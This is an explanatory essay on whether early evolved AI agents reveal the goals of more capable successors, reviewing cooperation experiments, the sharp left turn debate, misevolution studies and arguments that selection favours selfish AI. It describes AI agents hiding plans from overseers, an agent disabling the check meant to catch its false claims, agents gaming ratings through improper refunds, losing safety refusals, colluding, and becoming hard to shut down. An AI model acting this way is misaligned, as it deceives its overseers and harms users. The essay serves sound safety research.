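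Critics reply that evolution never had a single criterion. On their account, genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular place and time, and was never a target. Thick fur, for example, helps in one climate and is a burden in another. Winning at Go, by contrast, always involves surrounding more territory than the opponent, whatever the tactics. The critics conclude that humans cannot have missed evolution's target, because it had no fixed one. In their view, evolution produced particular drives that people still have. People still paint, though on canvas instead of cave walls, and an ancient Babylonian would have understood the wish to rid the world of smallpox.

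Those who see a warning here answer that the warning doesn't depend on a single target. A drive such as blinking more or less specifies the behaviour, but people have to reason about how to act on curiosity or the fear of death, and their conclusions can change abruptly when circumstances do. For nearly all of history nobody eradicated a disease, but once people learned how diseases work, they eradicated smallpox without needing any new drive. Critics can accept all of this and still ask why the new behaviour should count as a failure if it serves motives that earlier people would have recognized.

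The Price equation supports the critics' narrow point that selection has no aim. Fitness appears in it as a weight that determines how much each trait counts in the next generation, and nothing in the equation represents an aim. "Failure" also seems the wrong word for a process without aims. It fits developers better, because they want something from their agents. The warning doesn't depend on the word, because a criterion can determine for millions of years which animals leave descendants without any of them coming to care about it.

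The human case may still exaggerate the problem. Selection can act only on variants that exist, and no early human could have wanted to spread genes, because nobody had the concept. An agent built on a language model has been trained on text about genes, scores and selection, so it could in principle represent the standard it is selected by from the beginning. Such an agent could have as its goal whatever its developers are selecting for, but the same knowledge would make it easier for an agent with some other goal to work out what will score well.

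### Could selection produce kindness again?

Kindness is probably the human proxy goal that people would most like AI systems to share. Some researchers, including supporters of shard theory, are hopeful about this. According to shard theory, training builds a mind's values out of many separate drives, each reinforced in particular kinds of situation. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, summarized these researchers' hopes and gave his objections in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022).

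In his summary, the hopeful argument starts from the fact that a powerful AI will not appear fully formed. If it grows up among other agents that have desires, it will do well when it treats them nicely and badly when it crosses them. There may be few ways to succeed under these conditions, and a common one may be to make others' wishes part of one's own goals. This only has to happen often enough that developers who aim for it can get it.

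The evidence comes from humans, since it seems no simple change to their psychology would make them much better at leaving descendants, and sociopaths have not taken over the species. People are good at spotting cheats and those who want a deal but don't care about the other side. An AI that learned to care in a similar way might have no feeling for human art or humour, but it would respect what people want.

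Soares's first objection is that other traits can bring the same benefits as kindness. Kind people presumably left more children because they found it easier to form alliances and win trust. An agent could also gain allies and trust through a long record of honesty, or by having a mind whose thinking others can inspect. Two agents might also merge into one as soon as they meet. Humans cannot merge or open their minds to inspection, but software might be able to do both.

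The point about spotting cheats answers part of this well, because it means that caring and pretending to care have different effects. If others exposed pretenders in a fifth of their dealings, and exposure halved what they earned, agents that really cared would have a 10% advantage, a hundred times larger than that of the food seekers. But this works only against pretenders, and an agent that openly cares only about itself, and keeps its promises because it needs a good reputation, is not pretending.

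Language models can behave like that agent. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told eight models to pursue their own long-term interest in a donation game. Donors lost less by giving than recipients gained, and no two agents met twice. In a version with no fixed end, six of the eight models never gave anything. When recipients could post public comments about donors, cooperation rates ranged from 60% to 100% across the models. DeepSeek's V3.1 in reasoning mode, which had never given without the comments, now gave every time.

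Zhu and colleagues also ran games with a known last round, in which purely self-interested players have no reason to give at any point. The reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with the comments. Some ordinary chat models kept giving, but they may have failed to work out that giving no longer benefited them, so this isn't clear evidence of kindness. The experiments had no selection between generations, so the results cannot show which kind of agent would win in the long run. They do show that a group of agents can cooperate almost completely when each is instructed to look after itself, and Soares's objection depends on this being possible.

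Soares also objects that even a mind that adopts the goals of others has to settle how many of them to adopt and how strongly, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating bother it, and what separates tolerance from friendship. Humans settled these matters as they did because of the world their ancestors lived in and the brains they had. Soares expects a very different mind to settle them in ways that people would not recognize as kindness. For instance, people have learned to watch for the ways power corrupts humans, but it might corrupt an AI in some way that nobody is watching for.

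Supporters of the hopeful view can reply that an AI doesn't need the human version of kindness. Human cultures differ in how they punish cheats and how quickly they forgive, and people could live with many of these variations. So the two sides disagree about how wide the range of acceptable kindness is compared with the range that selection or training would produce, and neither side has measured either range.

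The third objection is that empathy may depend on how a mind is built. Soares finds it plausible that people understand each other with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining another person's pain can easily cause something like pain. An AI might have nothing close to human emotions, or it might represent people very differently from how it represents itself. In either case, the same social pressures would produce something other than empathy. He compares the hopeful view to that of someone who knows only horses and expects every good vehicle to be edible. He claims only that similar incentives can produce very different results in a different kind of mind, not that AI systems will definitely lack empathy.

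This objection is strongest against agents evolved from random weights. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing by and about people, so it starts with detailed representations of kindness, guilt and friendship. A model can represent compassion without having it, but the representation could make compassion much easier for training to reinforce. That advantage would come from the human writing, so it gives little reason to expect competition alone to make agents kind.

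Soares also argues that an AI might discard its kindness after reflecting on its own goals. This possibility matters more for an agent's successors than for what selection initially produces.

### Three populations under the same selection

If the outcome depends heavily on how a mind is built, different minds should respond differently to the same selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) comes close to testing this, though with language models that are now well out of date. It used a donor game in which 12 agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units of a resource each. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair chose how much to give, and the other received twice that amount.

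No two agents met more than once, so nobody could repay a gift directly. But donors could look up what the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on, for up to three steps. After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents wrote modified versions of the survivors' strategies and joined the survivors for the next game. This continued for ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes ran the whole process five times with each of three models.

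GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five runs. In several populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three runs and failed to in two. In a version with punishment, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

| Model | Average change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters in which the donor punished |
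|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% |

The final totals differed far more than these figures suggest, because gifts multiply. The average agent ends with 30,720 units if every donor gives everything, about 394 if every donor gives half, and about 19 if every donor gives a tenth.

The results for punishment fit Soares's point about detail. All three models could punish in the same way, but Claude populations rarely did and became richer, while Gemini populations punished so often that they became much poorer. A mind has to settle how readily to punish, and the models still differed on this after ten generations of selection.

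Claude's two failed runs suggest that the starting point matters too. In those runs, the first generation gave an average of 44% and 47%, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a population is bound to end up with everyone keeping what they have. But with only five runs, the two failures would have the two least generous starts one time in ten even if the starting point made no difference.

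It is less clear that selection caused the differences between models. The simple form of the Price equation assumes perfect copying, but here every newcomer rewrote the advice it received. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the agents whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were less so. Rewriting alone could therefore have made the populations diverge, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out. A version of the experiment with randomly chosen survivors, like the one in the market experiment, would have shown how much of the change came from rewriting.

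The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the agents cared about one another. The experimenters prompted every agent to end up with as many units as possible, so selection acted on strategies for a goal they had supplied. A generous Claude agent may have given out of kindness or to build a good reputation. An experimenter could try to find out by hiding the evolved agents' reputations and checking whether they still gave.

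### Newer models in other games

Later experiments changed both the game and the models, so none of those described below is a direct replication. Still, they give good reason to doubt that the 2024 ranking reflects a lasting difference between the three companies' models.

OpenAI's model went from last place to first in Zúñiga Bolívar's prisoner's dilemma. After GPT-5.4 Mini criticized and rewrote its own strategies, 70% of runs ended with only cooperative agents, the highest figure for any model and prompt. But with the most direct prompt, the four models behaved rather similarly, and the game's conditions made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

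| Conditions, with the most direct prompt | Runs that ended all aggressive, lowest to highest of four models | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 agents start out aggressive | 2–14% | 33% |
| 8 of 12 agents start out aggressive | 12–36% | 67% |
| 8 of 12 start out aggressive, and each move has a 10% chance of flipping | 52–63% | 67% |

Selection worked against aggression in every row, but only slightly once the agents made mistakes. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, aggressive agents took over in 77% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash runs under the conditions in the last row, more than chance would explain.

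Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, looked at larger groups. Three models wrote strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude for three games. In the first, players contribute to a shared fund. In the second, at least half of them must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, they harvest a resource that grows back only if they show restraint. The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who sometimes copied the choices of others, especially those who earned more. Selection was mild, since a user had a 50% chance of copying someone who earned the same and at most a 73% chance of copying someone who earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on how many agents played together. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst total the players could produce, to 100%, the best.

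| Game | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that small groups protect cooperation because some of them will, by chance, contain only cooperative agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 is very unlikely to contain only cooperative agents. Here, the same strategies and copying rule led to quite different populations when only the group size changed, though this does not settle whether selection among AI systems favours selfishness in general.

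GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both studies. In one, it was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models. In the other, its selfish strategies ended up with 65% of the users in the shared-fund game and 80% in the disaster game when groups had 64 members. This casts some doubt on the hope that social selection reliably makes agents kind, since all of these games were social. It also complicates Soares's emphasis on how a mind is built, because the model stayed the same while its surroundings changed.

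## Whether evolved agents reveal the goals of much more capable successors

GPT-5.4 Mini switched from cooperative to selfish play between games that it could already play. A successor, meaning a later and much more capable version of an agent, would also have abilities that the original lacked. The argument that early evolved agents reveal very little about their successors' goals has five premises:

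1. Many different goals fit the same record of success.
2. Greater capability opens options that no agent met during selection, and some of these options pull those goals apart.
3. Capable agents revise their own goals, and small differences in how they do so have large effects.
4. Some other process may produce the successors, so they need not inherit the goals.
5. An agent that understands it is facing a test may behave for the test.

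The conclusion doesn't need all five premises. Premises 1 and 2 matter only together, because without new options it would make no difference which of the goals that fit its behavior an agent had. Self-revision or a change of process could make a prediction wrong even if researchers had identified an early agent's goal exactly. If the agent tailored its behavior to the test, they couldn't identify that goal.

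### Options that only a successor has

A forager that steers towards food and one that steers towards green squares leave identical records, so premise 1 is true at least sometimes. Critics doubt that it matters often. Countless goals fit any record, but neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which is why a network trained on photographs of cats usually recognizes new ones. This tendency probably rules out most of the stranger goals, but it doesn't show which goal a forager has, since wanting green squares is about as simple as wanting food.

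In a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that mistakes in skills show up in ways that mistakes in goals do not. An agent with a false belief about where food grows goes hungry, and selection or training corrects the belief. An agent with a proxy goal loses nothing until it meets a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, its alignment (the match between its goals and what people want from it) will not extend as far.

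Suppose the foragers' successors learn to farm and to mix paint. The one that wants food will plant crops, and the one that wants green squares will paint the rocks green. Nobody could have seen this difference earlier, because no forager had paint. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the human example of people liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Someone who watched early humans eat might have predicted a liking for sugar and fat, but would hardly have predicted this preference. The essay predicts that artificial minds will care about equally odd correlates of whatever their training rewarded.

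Researchers could give the early foragers paint and watch what they did. They cannot run the same kind of test for the option that worries people most, taking power from humans. Watching an agent that is too weak to take power does not reveal whether it would if it could, and developers cannot safely give the chance to an agent that is strong enough. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems want. Premise 2 is therefore strong for the choices that matter most and weaker for ordinary ones, which researchers can often simulate.

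### Agents that revise their own goals

Soares's remaining objection to the hope for kindness is that a mind that can examine itself may reconsider which of its drives to keep. He thinks which ones it keeps depends heavily on the details of how it reflects.

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on an agent's starting weights and on how it reflects. An agent puts 51% of its weight on gathering food and 49% on protecting other agents. Each time it reflects, it squares both weights and rescales them to add up to 100%, which strengthens the stronger drive. After seven rounds, food has 99.4% of the weight. A second agent, using the same rule, starts with 49% on food and ends with 0.6%. A third starts with 51% on food but reflects without changing the proportions, so it stays at 51%.

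Researchers would have to watch roughly 10,000 choices between food and protection to tell the first two agents apart before either agent reflected. They would also need to know how each agent would revise itself, which they could not learn from agents too simple to reflect.

An agent with a single settled goal has a reason not to change it. If it wants food, for example, it can expect to gather less once it stops wanting food. Premise 3 therefore applies mainly to agents with several conflicting drives. Humans have conflicting drives, and selection may well produce other agents that do, since it favors whatever combination of drives works. Reflection could make successors easier to predict if it led agents with many different starting goals to the same final goals. Researchers would then learn about successors by studying reflection, and the early agents' goals would hardly matter.

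### Successors from a different process

Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that developers usually train each new AI from scratch. The new system may share its predecessor's design and much of its data, which could pass on some tendencies. But it doesn't inherit the weights, so a goal that arose by chance in the old system may never appear in the new one.

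Capable agents might also build their own successors. They would presumably want these successors to share their goals, but they would find this hard to ensure, as people do now. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, made this point in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, saying that an AI on its way to much greater ability probably has its own alignment problem to solve. An agent might be cautious and refuse to build a successor, or it might carelessly build one with different goals.

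Premise 4 is only that inheritance may fail. Developers can make inheritance more likely by keeping an evolved agent's weights and adding to them. But someone who studies evolved foragers to learn about commercial language models cannot rely on inheritance, because neither kind of system descends from the other.

### Behaving for the test

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described how tests might stop working as agents became more capable. The simplest agents only repeat what worked before. More imaginative ones use a model of the world to find new ways to reach their goals, and may plan further ahead. If such an agent's goals conflict with its operators' wishes, it may plot against them openly, because it hasn't yet considered that they are watching. A more capable agent works out how people react to its actions and conceals the plot. If people can also read its thoughts, it may eventually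 learn to disguise those.

Yudkowsky expected that if developers saw open plotting in a simple setting and trained it away, it would return in a harder setting where people could still detect it. If developers kept trying new methods, they would eventually find one that also passed in the harder setting but "kills you on the test set". In machine learning, developers use a validation set to compare methods and a test set for the final check. Yudkowsky's test set is the real world, with an AI clever enough to hide what it is doing.

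His prediction depends on how common sound methods are compared with methods that only seem to work. Suppose one method in 100 removes the plotting, and 5% of the others pass because the AI learns to hide the plotting. A method that passes then has a 17% chance of being sound, however many methods failed before it. If only 0.1% of the unsound methods passed, the chance would be 91%. Yudkowsky thinks sound methods are extremely rare. Many other researchers know about the danger but don't expect their methods to fail so suddenly and invisibly after working at every lower level of ability.

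Tallinn agreed that once an AI was hiding its plans, Yudkowsky's prediction would effectively have come true. He could picture the earlier stages as a program that searches through possible future moves and includes humans in its model of the world. But he could not see how to write even a toy program that learned to hide its own thinking, and Yudkowsky conceded that this was much harder to specify. Tallinn also doubted that AI ability would rise as steeply as Yudkowsky thought. In board games, AI took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best, and humans spent at least ten thousand generations with roughly their present brains. A slower rise would give researchers more agents of intermediate ability to study.

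Yudkowsky also suggested that evolutionary games between artificial agents could make the hiding stage come earlier. An agent that wins by working out what its rivals expect is practising the skill it would need to fool an examiner. The grid-world foragers are far too simple to do that, so their behaviour is honest, but it is the least relevant to a capable successor. Selection can produce something similar to deception without any understanding, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled the check meant to detect its false claims.

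### How much the argument takes away

Predicting successors' goals from early agents requires four things: researchers must identify the agent's real goal among those that fit its behavior, the agent must not be putting on an act for the test, the goal must survive the agent's revisions to itself, and the successor must inherit it. Suppose there are ten candidate goals and that, if any of these conditions fails, the prediction still has a one-in-ten chance of being right by luck.

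| Chance that each step goes right | Chance that the prediction is correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% |

A blind guess would be right 10% of the time. Early agents would therefore be well worth studying if each step were fairly reliable, but almost useless if each step usually failed. Nobody has measured how likely each step is to hold, and these probabilities may not be independent. The claim that early agents reveal "very little" is true only if the steps are about as unreliable as in the lower rows. The five premises make that plausible but don't establish it.

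### The sharp left turn

Soares expects the problem to arrive suddenly. In 2022 he described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities begin to work across many fields at once and its good behaviour fails to keep up. The AI might master physics and biological engineering without specific training in either, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected over generations for rocket engineering. If he is right, researchers may have few intermediate agents from which to learn how goals change.

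Pope objects that humans made their leap by overcoming a limit specific to evolution. In most animal species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. It passes on its genes, but selection changes those slowly. Human culture removed this limit by letting each generation teach the next.

Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Brains had been doing this learning all along, so they didn't need to improve suddenly.

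Ordinary AI training has no such hidden reserve, because developers put most of their computation into training one large model instead of running billions of learning steps inside each step of an outer search and throwing the results away. Pope argues that to repeat the human leap, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capability.

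He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap and to allow experiments along the way, and he expects most alignment methods to keep working.

This is a good objection to treating the human leap as a forecast for language models. But it is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to evolve general intelligence through competition, because an evolutionary search over agents that learn during their lives and then die has the two-level structure that Pope calls dangerous. Clune's AI-generating algorithms also deliberately combine an outer search with inner learning.

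Pope's arithmetic also suggests that researchers would have good reason to distrust earlier observations once agents with long lives began to teach each other. If agents make 1,000 learning steps in a lifetime and pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture adds only a tenth as much as selection does. If they make a million steps, it adds 100 times as much. These figures treat one learning step as equal to one step of selection, though Pope thinks the learning step is probably worth more.

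### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite lesson. If evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. Intelligence could have led humans to stop reproducing, but it didn't. Cannell says that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier ones that had died out.

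He thinks Soares mistakenly criticizes one part of a design while ignoring its overall score. Contraception reduces births, but evolution also gave people a wish for children and, in some cases, a conscious concern for their bloodline. If the other drives failed too often to produce children, the genes behind those wishes would become more common.

Readers of the essay replied that selection favours genes that become more frequent relative to other genes, even if the total falls. One described a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species. In an invented example, carriers leave 2% more offspring than others, but everyone's reproduction falls by 10% once the whole population carries the gene. The gene spreads anyway, because carriers always do better than their neighbours. Once everyone carries it, each generation is about 8% smaller than the last (1.02 × 0.90 = 0.918). By the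 readers' standard, humans plainly don't do what would most increase the share of their own genes, and many of them know it. Cannell answered that this detail doesn't affect his point, since humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

Cannell is describing how the species has fared, while his critics are describing what its members want. Both can be right, but neither point shows how well early goals predict later ones. The human case is more encouraging on that question than either side's argument suggests. A correct list of people's drives 100,000 years ago, such as hunger, lust, ambition and love of their children, would still be mostly accurate today. Predicting what people would do with those drives once they had cities, ice cream and contraception would have been much harder.

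But humans never went through the change that premise 4 describes, because they kept the same kind of brain and the same way of passing on genes. Cannell's safeguard also works only as fast as selection does. Groups with few children should eventually shrink, but culture can change a population's habits long before then. Similarly, a line of AI systems might go through many revisions before selection removed a bad one.

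### Ngo's chief executive

Ngo, who suggested evolving general skills through competition, also argued that motivations formed early can persist through later training. His example is an AI meant to work as a chief executive. A company's results can take years to appear, so nobody could give the AI millions of attempts at the job. It would have to learn general skills elsewhere and then adapt with comparatively little training, and it would bring its existing motivations to the job.

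If goals persist, researchers should be able to infer a successor's goals from its predecessor's. This is mostly compatible with the claim that early agents reveal little, because the two claims concern different stages of development. Ngo's early motivations belong to an agent that already has general skills but has yet to learn a particular job. The five premises concern much earlier agents, such as foragers whose descendants have most of their selection still ahead of them. Selection may replace a forager's goal many times before general skills appear. Once an agent has those skills, a few months of practice at running a company may barely change its goal.

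A goal can also persist without anyone identifying it. The forager that wants green squares could keep that goal through later training while its developers believed it wanted food. Ngo would then be right that goals persist, but the developers' prediction would still be wrong. Persistence is part of what makes proxy goals worrying, since developers could otherwise train them away at the end.

Together, the two views suggest studying agents just after they become general, before anyone retrains them for a job. At that point premise 4 has little force, because the successor keeps the same weights, but premise 5 has more, because a general agent may understand tests. To measure persistence directly, researchers could also evolve agents with a known proxy goal, give them different amounts of training on another task, and record how much training it takes before the old goal stops affecting their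 choices.

### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes, whose research draws on neuroscience, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how independently people imagine the AI working. He describes progress as having three ingredients: producing new ideas or variants, selecting the better ones, and building further on those. Evolution and science both have all three. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data.

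In Byrnes's reconstruction of the case for the sharp left turn, an AI with all three ingredients could keep learning in the same way and create new options for itself that its training never covered. Failures would keep correcting its skills, since a machine with a faulty design doesn't work, but nothing would correct its goals in the same way. Byrnes thinks Pope considers how quickly AI systems can pass on ideas but leaves out selection and accumulation.

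The opposite view, that alignment could extend further than capability, is easier to accept if people stay closely involved, because they can judge new options as they come up and correct the AI before it acts on many of them. Byrnes also presents a case for this view, and he doesn't consider human evolution a very good analogy for AI training. He is still mostly pessimistic, although he suggests some approaches that might work.

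This distinction affects how far anyone can extrapolate from evolved agents. In a breeder scenario, people can examine each generation and need to predict only the next one. Agents in an ecosystem scenario could go through many generations without anyone inspecting them, so a prediction made at the start would have to hold for all of those generations.

When a reader pointed out that no sharp left turn had happened yet, Byrnes replied in January 2025 that the public models of the time did not select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. For example, a model could detect a mistake during a conversation, but this didn't permanently change its knowledge. By the end of that year, researchers were testing agents that stored strategies, rewrote their own procedures or trained on their own output, and some checked whether the agents stayed safe.

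### Does safe behaviour survive self-modification?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after they modified themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and stored the strategies it found useful. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. In another experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the procedure that a group of agents followed when writing code. The winning procedure, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. It tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful one.

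In a further experiment, agents received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then a new case in which the action that had worked best before would harm someone. One medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good ratings, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After a simple warning in the prompt |
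|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Optimized coding procedure | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Records of past cases | Unsafe actions, average across models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The result in the last row partly reflects the test's design, since the researchers wrote all 40 cases so that past success conflicted with the user's interests. The result for stored strategies is less easily explained by the test's design, because those strategies came from ordinary software work. Some of the drop in refusals may still come from filling the prompt with coding advice, which could make any request look like another coding job. Warning the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate, but not to its original level.

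Models that trained on tasks they had invented themselves also became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual in the runs that Shao and colleagues followed over time. In contrast, when an agent that learned from memory handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds, its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Someone who had tested it only for the first 50 rounds would have seen no decline and wrongly predicted that it would stay safe.

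Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied whether agents keep a trained habit when experience seems to count against it. They trained two versions of a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics, one with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO. An agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so on hard problems the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agents then gained experience with easy problems, where they rarely needed the tool, before facing hard ones.

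| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two trained versions started out more accurate than the untrained one and finished slightly less accurate, which suggests that the added training had not made their habit of using a coding tool robust. But using a coding tool is very different from holding a value such as honesty. Giving up the tool also lowered these agents' scores on hard problems, so they seem more likely to have learned a bad lesson from easy problems than to have acted selfishly.

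Han and colleagues also had eight agents decide whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent could therefore expect to profit from colluding if it thought success was more likely than not. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion lowered the rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. The agents then saw one another's results. Collusion spread over the three rounds when it needed only two or four agents. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged it, and it often fell almost to zero. Training changed the initial rate of collusion, but the number of colluders required had more effect on the final rate.

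In a bargaining game, by contrast, the trained behaviour mostly lasted. Over six rounds, agents had to push a shared value up or down according to their role. Those trained with DPO to follow their roles rarely broke them throughout, while GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen model without this training broke theirs increasingly often. Safe or intended behaviour can evidently survive some kinds of experience, but it isn't yet clear from these studies which kinds.

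All of these changes in capability are far smaller than the one the argument concerns. Stored memories and new procedures did not change the underlying model's weights. The self-trained models changed their weights but stayed the same size, and the agents that gave up their coding tool became worse at mathematics. The human brain has about 60 million times as many connections as the hide-and-seek agents had weights. The comparison is crude, but there is still an enormous range that no experiment has covered. Agents far more capable than these might keep their goals better, perhaps because they understand them better, or they might lose them in ways that small experiments cannot reproduce. But an early record of safe behaviour can mislead even without a large increase in ability, as the customer-service agent showed after a single generous refund.

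## Whether continued competition makes AI goals predictable

Someone might have predicted the customer-service agent's refunds by ignoring its early record and asking what earned it high ratings. The same approach might predict the goals of AI in general. If competition between agents never stops, the goals of the early agents may not matter, because whichever goals win will eventually replace them.

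Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose agents with one goal leave 5% more copies per generation than agents with another, in a population so large that chance hardly matters. The more successful kind will grow from half of the population to 99% in about 95 generations. It takes about 189 generations if it starts at 1%, and 378 if it starts at one in a million. Its starting share affects how long it takes to dominate, but not whether it does.

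Continued competition makes AI goals predictable only if some goals have a lasting advantage over others. Those goals also have to lead to different behaviour, since selection can't separate goals that do equally well. Predicting which goals will spread then requires knowing which have the advantage. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selfish agents to have it.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

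Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. Animals, for example, behave selfishly without trying to spread their genes. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths.

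The argument comes down to six premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will leave people with little control over which kinds spread.
5. Without such control, selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with humans.

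If all six are true, the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they are hard to dispute because armies and companies want different agents, builders reuse old designs and data, and customers abandon some products for others. For premise 3, Hendrycks lists traits that could help an agent spread. One is being useful, though seeming useful would also work. People who reward an AI for answers they believe to be true also reward it for sharing their mistaken beliefs. Another trait is being hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one AI system but has built its daily operations around a second, the second is more likely to still be there in ten years, even if neither wants to survive.

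Premise 4 rests partly on history. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play better than Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Hendrycks expects developers to keep giving up control in exchange for performance, because those who refuse will fall behind. AI generations could also be as short as ten minutes, in which case 378 of them would take less than three days.

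Premise 4 requires that developers lose control over which systems get copied. This history shows only that they gave up a good deal of understanding.

Hendrycks supports premise 5 by pointing out that a population of altruists is unstable, since a few selfish members can live off everyone else's generosity and leave more offspring. Altruism exists in nature, so defending premise 6 requires explaining why the causes of altruism would not protect people. One cause is the expectation of getting something in return. Humans seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and a far more capable AI might have as little to gain from humans.

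Another cause is kinship. Biologists expect a habit of helping relatives to spread when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how much the recipient gains, and *c* is how much the helper loses. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more comes out ahead, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one it lost. Between a human and an AI, *r* is roughly zero, so no gain is large enough. Between two exact copies of an AI, *r* is 1, so each should help the other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Kinship would therefore make AI systems favour one another over people.

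Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning would keep very intelligent agents from harming people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the agents act on them. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 34%. Moral reasoning could instead lead an AI to maximize total pleasure, and it might then replace people with machines that could feel more pleasure using less energy.

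Premise 6 applies only once AI systems no longer need people. Until then, humans own the computers and the money, so AI systems benefit from cooperating with them. The conclusion also concerns behaviour more than goals. A parasite can behave selfishly without wanting anything, so even a correct prediction of selfish behaviour would not establish what a capable agent was trying to achieve.

### Domesticated, not wild

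Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wolves in a forest meet them, and so do dogs whose breeder keeps the gentlest puppies. Dogs that attack people often die young or leave no puppies, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then switches to a narrower one, blind selection, to conclude that AI will be selfish.

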